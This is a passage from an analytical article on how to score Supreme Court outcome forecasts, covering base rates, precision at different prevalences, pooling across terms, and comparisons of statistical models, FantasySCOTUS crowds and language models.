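These probabilities are correct only if the disagreements are independent, which is doubtful because cases in the same term share influences such as the political climate. If an unusual term makes several affirmances easier to predict, nine disagreements contain less information about future terms than nine unrelated ones would.

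A scorer can avoid this problem by treating each term as one observation. If a forecaster has no real advantage over the constant forecast and terms are independent, the chance of beating it in all five terms is at most 1/32, or about 0.03, however strongly the cases within each term are linked. However, collecting five terms takes five years.

Votes are even more closely linked, because a surprising case can make the forecasts for several justices wrong at once. Suppose a test has $N$ votes, $m$ in each case, and $\rho$ is the correlation between whether forecasts for two votes in the same case are right. The votes then tell a scorer about as much about accuracy as the following number of independent votes:

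$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If we assume a correlation of 0.3 between forecasts in the same case, the 501 votes in OT2024 provide about as much information as 150 independent votes. If the forecasts in each case were always all correct or all incorrect, that number would fall to 56. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a similar situation, in which a test asks several questions about the same passage. In small samples, even the usual correction for grouping gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was reliable.

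Stiglitz reports a p-value of 0.02 for the difference between the model's accuracy on Justice Sotomayor's votes (86%) and on Justice Alito's (67%). A test that treats the two sets of votes as separate samples gives the same value, but the justices voted on nearly the same cases, so a paired test would be better. These are also the highest and lowest of nine accuracies, and the largest gap in such a group will often look significant by chance.

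An outcome can also depend on the previous one, which changes the baseline. Briggs and Ruppert analysed rain forecasts for Oklahoma City, where it rained after 27% of wet days and 19% of dry ones. "No rain" was the better simple forecast after both, so they tested whether the rain forecasts beat it in each case. If rain had usually followed rain, a skilful forecaster would have had to beat a rule that predicted rain after every wet day.

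### Precision at a different base rate

Even with unlimited data, precision from one year may not apply to the next, because it depends on the base rate $p$ as well as on recall $r$ and the false positive rate $f$. Out of $N$ cases, a forecaster correctly predicts "affirm" in $prN$ and wrongly predicts it in $(1-p)fN$. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the precision formula used earlier, which is a form of Bayes' rule. Dividing the first by the second gives a simpler form:

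$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{r}{f}$$

The left side is the odds that an "affirm" forecast is right. The first factor on the right is the odds of affirmance before the forecast, and the second, $r/f$, is the number by which the forecast multiplies those odds. For Stiglitz's model, $r/f$ is 0.467/0.049, or about 9.6. The table applies this ratio to courts with different shares of affirmances.

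| Share of affirmances | Precision of "affirm" | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of "always reverse" | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 90% | 90% | 3% |
| 27% (OT2024) | 78% | 82% | 73% | 33% |
| 45% | 89% | 73% | 55% | 41% |

The forecaster's ability to recognise each outcome is the same in all three rows. But precision rises down the table while accuracy falls, so someone comparing years could conclude that the forecaster had improved or got worse, depending on which figure they used.

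*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured how wrong a precision estimate can be when it is carried over to a dataset with a different base rate. A detector had a precision of 100% in one dataset, where every case was positive, and 91% in another, where 82% were. A user might have expected the average, about 95%, in a third dataset where only 10.5% were positive, but the precision there was 18.3%. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%, using the detector's recall in the third dataset. A user wouldn't normally know that recall in advance, so the result confirms the formula more than it shows how well anyone could have forecast the precision.

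To compare years fairly, a scorer can restate precision at one common base rate. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) does this by changing the weight of each false positive. (Its "calibration" means this adjustment, not agreement between probabilities and frequencies.) If the actual base rate is $p$ and the common one is $p_0$, then

$$\text{restated precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + w\,FP} \qquad w = \frac{p\,(1-p_0)}{p_0\,(1-p)}$$

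At a common base rate of 10%, each of the model's two false positives counts as 3.3, which gives 7/(7 + 6.6), or 52%, as in the table. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* proposes a version that gives all outcomes the same base rate. For court forecasts, a recent long-run average is more useful because it is closer to the base rate in the terms that people want to forecast.

The choice of base rate can also change which forecaster looks better. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows this for F1 and for the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a bolder forecaster than Stiglitz's model has a recall of 80% for affirmances and a false positive rate of 25%. If 27% of cases are affirmances, the bolder forecaster has the higher F1, 0.64 against 0.58. If 10% are, Stiglitz's model has the higher F1, 0.49 against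 0.40. Brabec and colleagues warn that researchers could pick the base rate at which their own method scores best, and recommend plotting the score over a range of base rates.

Restating a score doesn't remove its sampling error. The model's false positive rate comes from only two errors in 41 reversals, and its Wilson interval runs from 1% to 16%. Across that interval, precision at a 10% base rate could range from 24% to 79%, even if the recall of 47% were exact. Brabec and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in precision depends on the relative errors in recall and the false positive rate, so an error of a few hundredths of a percentage point can make precision very uncertain if the false positive rate is itself very low. In one of their examples, the false positive rate is 0.1% ± 0.05 points and recall is 60% ± 6 points. At some base rates, the resulting range for precision is 31 points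 wide.

All of these corrections assume that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes, but both may change. If the justices began accepting many more cases to settle conflicts between circuits, affirmances could become more common and different in kind, and the model might correctly predict a larger or smaller share of them.

### Test sets balanced to 50/50

Researchers sometimes change the base rate themselves by keeping all the rare outcomes in a test set and dropping most of the common ones. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) argues that this can be reasonable for training data but not for test data, where it removes false positives that users will encounter and so inflates precision and F1.

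The correction is easy if the researchers dropped cases at random. A balanced test has equal numbers of each outcome, so multiplying the odds that a positive forecast is correct by the real base-rate odds gives the real odds that it is correct, which convert to the real precision. A published precision of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. With 27% affirmances, the real odds are 9 × 27/73, or about 3.3 to 1, a precision of 77%. With a base rate of 10%, precision is 50%, and with Finley's 1.8% it is 14%. Accuracy needs correcting too, because on a balanced set it equals balanced accuracy, which is 71% for Stiglitz's model and 50% for "always reverse".

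Dropping cases also wastes information. Balancing the OT2024 test would discard 26 of the 41 reversals, and the result would depend on whether the model's two false positives were among them. Both would be discarded 40% of the time, giving the model a precision of 100%, and both would remain 13% of the time.

Some researchers drop cases for the opposite reason, to make a test set match the real base rate. Brabec and colleagues tested this with an image classifier for agamas, a kind of lizard shown in 0.1% of a large collection of pictures. To estimate performance at a base rate of 1%, they randomly discarded pictures without agamas until 5,000 were left, and repeated this 30 times. The precision-recall curves varied considerably between draws. They recommend keeping every case and correcting precision with the formula.

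### Combining years

Pooling several terms into one confusion matrix reduces sampling error, but it can also make unskilled forecasts look skilled. In this invented example, the Court mostly reverses in the first term and mostly affirms in the second.

| | Reversed | Affirmed | Baseline for the period | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 45 | 15 | "Always reverse": 45 right (75%) | 43 right (72%) |
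| Year 2 | 24 | 36 | "Always affirm": 36 right (60%) | 34 right (57%) |
| Both years pooled | 69 | 51 | "Always reverse": 69 right (58%) | 77 right (64%) |

The forecaster loses to the baseline in each year but beats the best constant forecast over both years combined. Someone could do this by predicting "reverse" almost every time in the first year and "affirm" almost every time in the second. Foreseeing the change in the more common outcome might be an achievement, but it requires no knowledge of individual cases.

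This can't happen to accuracy if the same outcome dominates every year, because the pooled baseline is then the sum of the yearly ones. It can therefore affect studies of the Court's whole history, such as Katz and colleagues' study of two centuries of decisions, but not studies of recent terms, in which reversals have always outnumbered affirmances.

Pooling terms with different base rates can also inflate the area under the ROC curve and the Brier skill score. Suppose a forecaster gave every OT2015 case a 64% chance of reversal and every OT2021 case an 82% chance, the actual rates in those terms. Within each term, the area would be 0.5 and the skill score zero, because every case gets the same probability. Pooling the two terms would raise the area to 0.61 and the skill score to 4%.

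Meteorologists met this problem when they combined forecasts from places with different climates. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine two small islands, one usually warm and the other usually cold, where nobody can predict the weather beyond each island's usual climate. They generated random forecasts from each island's climate and pooled the results. All three scores they tried showed apparent skill, which increased as the climates grew further apart. A surprisingly good ROC curve that Hamill had earlier published for wind forecasts five days ahead helped prompt the study. Hamill and Juras also quote the statistician William Cochran, who warned in 1954 against combining two-by-two tables when the probability of the event may vary between them.

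Their remedy is to compare each group with its own base rate and then average the skill scores, weighting each group by its number of cases. This removes the false skill, but a skill score can fall far below zero and can't exceed 100%, so a term with few affirmances can pull the average down sharply. For the imaginary forecaster who is 75% accurate in every term from OT2015 to OT2024, the simple average of the ten skill scores relative to "always reverse" is 3%, and the average weighted by cases is 4%.

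A steadier method is to total the forecaster's errors and the baselines' errors across all terms, then calculate one skill score from the two totals. Over the ten terms, the 75% forecaster would make about 172 errors and "always reverse" would make 189, giving a skill score of 9%. In the two-year example, the forecaster made 43 errors and the yearly baselines made 39, so the skill score is −10%, correctly showing that the forecaster did worse than the baseline in both years. Comparing the 43 errors with the 51 made by "always reverse" would give +16%.

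CAWCR warns that pooling can mask variations in performance. A forecaster with an overall skill score of 9% might have been equally good throughout, or very good until the Court's membership changed and useless since. A table with one row per term, giving the four counts and the baseline's accuracy, lets readers distinguish these cases. It also lets them combine the terms differently or leave out those before the change.

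## How published Supreme Court forecasts fare under these measures

Published Supreme Court forecasts have headline accuracies from 59% to 83%. In recent terms, always predicting reversal would have been between 64% and 82% accurate. Some studies don't report how often the Court reversed in the cases they used, and most don't report how many affirmances the forecaster correctly predicted. Readers can sometimes calculate one or both of these from other published figures.

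### The 2002 contest between a model and legal experts

*Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* describes a contest that Martin, Quinn and colleagues ran in October Term 2002. A statistical model and a panel of legal experts predicted the outcomes of the term's cases before oral argument.

The model was a set of decision trees fitted to 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. It used six facts about each case:

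- the circuit it came from
- the legal issue
- the type of petitioner
- the type of respondent
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner challenged the constitutionality of a law or practice

Two decision trees predicted whether a ruling would be unanimous. If they didn't settle the forecast, nine more trees each predicted one justice's vote. The expert panel consisted of 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of the 83 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Each expert predicted only cases in their own field.

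The model was right in 51 of 68 cases (75.0%), and the experts were right in 101 of 171 predictions (59.1%). Using the experts' majority view in each case helped only a little. The majority was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21, and the experts were evenly divided in the other seven.

Martin and colleagues don't report how many of the 68 rulings the Court reversed. If it reversed 63%, the average over the 35 terms to 2015, "always reverse" would have been right in 43 cases and the model's skill score would be 32%. If it reversed 75%, the skill score would be zero. At either rate, the experts' 59% accuracy is lower than that of "always reverse".

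Martin and colleagues counted vacated and partly reversed rulings as reversals and left out two rulings that survived because the Court divided evenly. Both choices raised the baseline. After finding a bug in the code that turned the trees into forecasts, they replaced the forecasts first posted on the project's website. The 75% figure evidently comes from the corrected forecasts.

The experts could have scored below the baseline and still had some ability to tell reversals from affirmances. Suppose the Court reversed 71% of the cases. Experts with that ability could have reached 59% accuracy by correctly predicting 55% of the reversals and 70% of the affirmances. But they could also have reached 59% without it, by correctly predicting 75% of the reversals and 20% of the affirmances.

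The article doesn't break down the errors by outcome, but it gives one example of a missed affirmance. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, a dispute over moving a lawsuit from state to federal court, the model predicted a 5–4 reversal, while all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous affirmance. According to Washington University's *Supreme Court decisions predicted by online computer program*, the project's website listed the predictions and actual outcome for every case, so anyone with that list could count both the reversals and the missed affirmances.

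### What the FantasySCOTUS crowd got right

In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, a free online league whose players predict each justice's vote. In *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) analysed the predictions of 7,284 players on 425 cases from OT2011 to OT2016. Players could change their predictions until midnight before the decision, so they knew much more than the 2002 experts did.

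The simplest way to turn thousands of predictions into one forecast is a majority vote of all players. Another is to "follow the leader" by copying whoever has the best record so far. The researchers tried 277,201 combinations of rules about whom to include and how much weight to give each player. Their headline figure, 80.8%, is the accuracy of the best combination, which used the 22 highest-ranked players with at least five earlier predictions and gave more weight to those near the top.

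"Always reverse" would have been right in 64.6% of the cases. Katz and colleagues give accuracy and F1 for four example models but no errors by outcome. The missing figures can be recovered, because the baseline's F1 of 78.4% shows that reversal is the positive class. If $A$ is accuracy, the share of all cases that the model correctly called reversals is

$$\frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

Subtracting this from $A$ gives the share that it correctly called affirmances. Dividing each share by the base rate of its outcome gives recall.

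| Crowd model | Accuracy | F1, reversals | Reversals caught | Affirmances caught | Precision of "affirm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all players | 66.4% | 69.2% | 58% | 81% | 52% |
| Follow the leader | 65.7% | 71.2% | 66% | 66% | 51% |
| Follow the leader, at least five cases | 72.8% | 78.7% | 78% | 64% | 61% |
| Best of 277,201 | 80.8% | 85.2% | 86% | 72% | 73% |
| "Always reverse" | 64.6% | 78.4% | 100% | 0% | undefined |

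The simple majority caught four-fifths of the affirmances, although it beat the constant forecast by only 1.8 points on accuracy and was well behind it on F1. Unlike most forecasts, it predicted "affirm" too often, in about 55% of cases when the Court affirmed in 35%. A law firm worried mainly about missing an affirmance might have preferred it to the best model.

The 80.8% accuracy benefits from hindsight, because nobody could have known in 2011 which of the 277,201 combinations would score highest. The average combination is a fairer guide, and it beat "always reverse" by 9.5 points, with an accuracy of about 74% and a skill score of 27%. Only eight combinations failed to beat that baseline, so the crowd's lead doesn't depend on a lucky choice of rules. But all the combinations used the same players and cases, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than thousands of separate tests would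 be.

How the study coded outcomes may matter more. Ballotpedia's counts for OT2010 to OT2016 give a reversal rate of about 70%, compared with the study's 64.6%. If the study coded some vacated or partly reversed rulings differently from Ballotpedia, applying Ballotpedia's rules would change both the crowd's accuracy and the baseline.

The league still publishes the crowd's accuracy each summer. The next table compares those figures with reversal rates from Ballotpedia's counts, which cover slightly different sets of cases.

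| Term | Crowd's accuracy | "Always reverse" | Crowd's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OT2021 | 81% | 81.8% | −1 |
| OT2022 | 75% | 71.2% | +4 |
| OT2023 | 83.1% | 74.6% | +8 |
| OT2024 | 76.4% | 74.6% | +2 |

The first two figures come from The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022* and the last two from its *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). The crowd's 81% in OT2021 was higher than its 75% a year later, but only the 75% beat the constant forecast.

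Individual players can do far better than the crowd. The OT2024 winner predicted 98% of the votes correctly, scoring 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points at ten points per correct vote. But that record was known only at the end of the term. Copying the leader during the term does much worse (65.7% in the earlier table), probably because a leader with few predictions may just have been lucky.

### Six forecasters on the same term

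Stiglitz compared several forecasters on a single term, OT2024, which removes most of the differences in base rate. He retrained two older models, the random forest that Katz, Bommarito and Blackman had tested on two centuries of decisions and a simplified version of the OT2002 model, which he trained on terms since OT2010.

| Forecaster | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
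| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Random forest | 68% | 75% |
| Random forest, using only facts known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| OT2002 model, retrained | 68% | 72% |
| "Always reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The older models show almost no skill at predicting case outcomes. The random forest was right in one more case than "always reverse", and that advantage disappeared when Stiglitz removed information that became available only after the argument, such as how long the Court took to decide. The retrained OT2002 model did slightly worse than "always reverse". (Its 72% isn't a possible score on 56 cases, so it must have been tested on a slightly different set.) On votes, all three were about three points ahead of the baseline.

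Stiglitz's conclusion that his model beat human crowds at the case level rests on very few cases. His breakdown by vote margin covers 54 cases, and its percentages imply that the model was right in 44 and the crowd in 42. The model correctly predicted one more 8–1 decision and one more 7–2 decision than the crowd did, and they tied at every other margin. The crowd also had an advantage over the model, because players could wait for news and commentary after the argument.

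The published figures don't break down the crowd's errors by outcome. The crowd was right in 42 of 55 cases. If the 55 cases included the same 15 affirmances as Stiglitz's set, the crowd correctly predicted at least two of them and possibly all 15, so it could have done better or worse than his model, which caught seven.

### Language models and the risk of known answers

Language models can forecast a case from the briefs and the argument transcript without special training. That makes them easy to test, but a model's training data may already include the decision it is supposed to predict.

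Stiglitz cites a 2026 study by Amit Haim and co-authors, *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?*, which tested several general-purpose models on OT2023 and found accuracies from 76% to 82%. By Ballotpedia's counts, always predicting reversal is 74.6% accurate on that term's 59 plainly decided cases. On a set of that size, the weakest model was about one case ahead of this constant forecast, and the best was about four ahead. The FantasySCOTUS crowd, at 83%, was about one case ahead of the best model. Stiglitz couldn't tell how the models compare with his own on F1 or calibration.

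The Court finished OT2023 at the start of July 2024. Any model trained on later text could have learned the results from the opinions or news reports, and telling it to ignore them might not work. A few memorized outcomes could account for the lead of one to four cases. Readers therefore need each model's training cut-off date and, ideally, separate scores for cases decided before and after it.

Stillwell and Harrington largely avoided this problem by using every argued case from OT2025. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all since superseded. All four came out before the term began in October 2025, so their original training data couldn't have included its decisions. A model with web search could still have looked up a case the Court had already decided.

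Stillwell and Harrington found that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but that conventional metrics overstated the models' ability. Their abstract doesn't give accuracy figures or the share of decisions that were reversals. The base rate alone would not explain their finding, because their main criticism is about how the justices divide.

An earlier study shows how a weak baseline can make a language model look capable. In *Blind Judgement*, Hamilton (2023) trained nine small models, each on one justice's written opinions, and had them vote on 96 cases from 2010 to 2016. The main result was "better-than-random accuracy". In the FantasySCOTUS data, which cover nearly the same years, always predicting reversal was about 15 percentage points more accurate than random guessing.

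*The Economist*'s SCOTUSbot is harder to assess. *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) explains that the tool builds a "digital twin" of each justice from votes, speeches and writings, then uses the nine twins to predict a decision. The article describes two earlier versions as "reasonably accurate" on important rulings but gives no score.

SCOTUSbot's forecasts have the advantage of appearing before the decisions. In May 2026 it predicted that President Trump would lose *Trump v. Barbara*, the birthright citizenship case, by 8–1. The administration had asked the Court to overturn the ruling below and lost, so the forecast was a correct "affirm" call, but one correct call can't establish a success rate.

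SCOTUSbot covers only selected headline cases, according to Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025). This also limits what any score for it could show. The reversal rate among those cases may be quite different from the term's rate of about 70%, which would make the term's rate the wrong baseline.

Informal impressions of language models conflict. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), Blackman writes that AI has "completely obliterated" his league's earlier work and would be far more accurate than its old algorithm, which peaked at about 70%. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* calls language models "notoriously bad" at predicting the Court's decisions. Forecasts posted in advance and scored over a complete term would be better evidence than either remark. Stiglitz is posting live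 forecasts for October Term 2025 on a research website.

### The second imbalance: how the justices divide

Individual votes are also imbalanced, because the justices tend to vote in two ideological blocs, currently six conservatives and three liberals. A forecaster can get many votes right by assuming that each justice will stay with their bloc, just as always predicting reversal gets many cases right.

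Suppose a model predicts a 6–3 reversal with the three liberals dissenting. The table shows how that forecast scores against five possible decisions.

| Actual decision | Votes right | Winner right | Split right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–3 to reverse, the three liberals dissenting | 9 of 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 7–2 to reverse, two liberals dissenting | 8 of 9 | Yes | No |
| 9–0 to reverse | 6 of 9 | Yes | No |
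| 5–4 to affirm, two conservatives joining the liberals | 7 of 9 | No | No |
| 9–0 to affirm | 3 of 9 | No | No |

The forecast gets more votes right when it names the wrong winner in a 5–4 case than when it names the right winner in a unanimous one. In *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, Feldman (2026) notes more generally that a model can predict votes with high accuracy and still name the wrong winner, because the few votes it gets wrong may be the decisive ones.

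In two contests, the ranking of forecasters depended on whether they were scored on votes or on cases. In OT2002, the experts were slightly better than the model on votes, 67.9% to 66.7%, but 16 points worse on cases. The experts did worst on Justice O'Connor, whose vote was often decisive. In OT2024, the crowd was seven points better than Stiglitz's model on votes but six points worse on cases.

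The language models that Stillwell and Harrington tested relied on the usual ideological alignment and predicted ideologically divided decisions too often, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

Ideological splits are rarer than news coverage suggests. According to SCOTUSblog's *Statpack OT24 Final June 27* (2025), 42% of decisions in the October 2024 term were unanimous, 15% were 6–3, and only 9% were 6–3 with the three liberals dissenting. Suppose a model predicted that last split in 30 of 100 cases, including all nine where it occurred. Its precision would be 30%. If the other 21 decisions were unanimous for the side the model had picked, it would get 63 of 900 votes wrong. Those errors would lower its vote accuracy by seven percentage points but leave its case accuracy unchanged.

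The OT2002 model had a similar weakness. It predicted that Justice O'Connor would vote to reverse every liberal ruling, as Sherry (2004) points out in *What's Law Got to Do With It?* The model did well in politically prominent areas such as civil rights and economic regulation, but badly in eight cases about judicial power, most of them narrow procedural disputes. In those eight cases, it correctly predicted only one of Justice Ginsburg's votes and one of Justice Breyer's. The experts were right about 95% of the time on Ginsburg and 84% on Breyer. Eight cases are too few to measure the gap precisely, but an error rate of seven in eight suggests that the model was applying a pattern that didn't fit.

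The OT2024 results also fit this explanation. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted 86% of the votes in 6–3 decisions, many of which followed ideological lines, but only 66% in 7–2 decisions. The crowd correctly predicted eight of nine 6–3 cases but only five of ten 7–2 cases.

To expose reliance on ideology, a scorer can add a second baseline for votes, which predicts that the six conservative justices will vote to reverse liberal rulings and affirm conservative ones, and that the three liberals will do the opposite. This rule can be applied before the decision, once the lower court's ruling has been classified as liberal or conservative. If a model doesn't beat this baseline, its score doesn't show that the model uses any other information about the case. To check whether a model predicts ideological splits too often, the scorer can build a confusion matrix with "divided along ideological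 lines" as the positive class and report precision and recall.

### The studies side by side

The margins below are in percentage points on cases. Baselines marked with an asterisk come from Ballotpedia's counts for the same term.

| Forecast | Headline accuracy | "Always reverse" | Margin | Errors by outcome published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OT2002 statistical model | 75% | Not reported | Unknown | No, but the project posted forecasts and outcomes |
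| OT2002 legal experts | 59% | Not reported | Unknown | No |
| FantasySCOTUS, best of 277,201 models, OT2011–16 | 80.8% | 64.6% | +16 | No, but recoverable from accuracy and F1 |
| FantasySCOTUS, average model, OT2011–16 | 74% | 64.6% | +9.5 | No |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd, OT2024 | 76% | 73% | +3 | No |
| Older models rerun on OT2024 | 72–75% | 73% | −1 to +2 | No |
| Stiglitz's model, OT2024 | 82% | 73% | +9 | Yes |
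| Haim and co-authors, OT2023 | 76–82% | 75%* | +1 to +7 | Not in Stiglitz's summary |
| Stillwell and Harrington, OT2025 | None in the abstract | None in the abstract | Unknown | Not in the abstract |
| SCOTUSbot, selected cases | "Reasonably accurate" | Not reported | Unknown | No |
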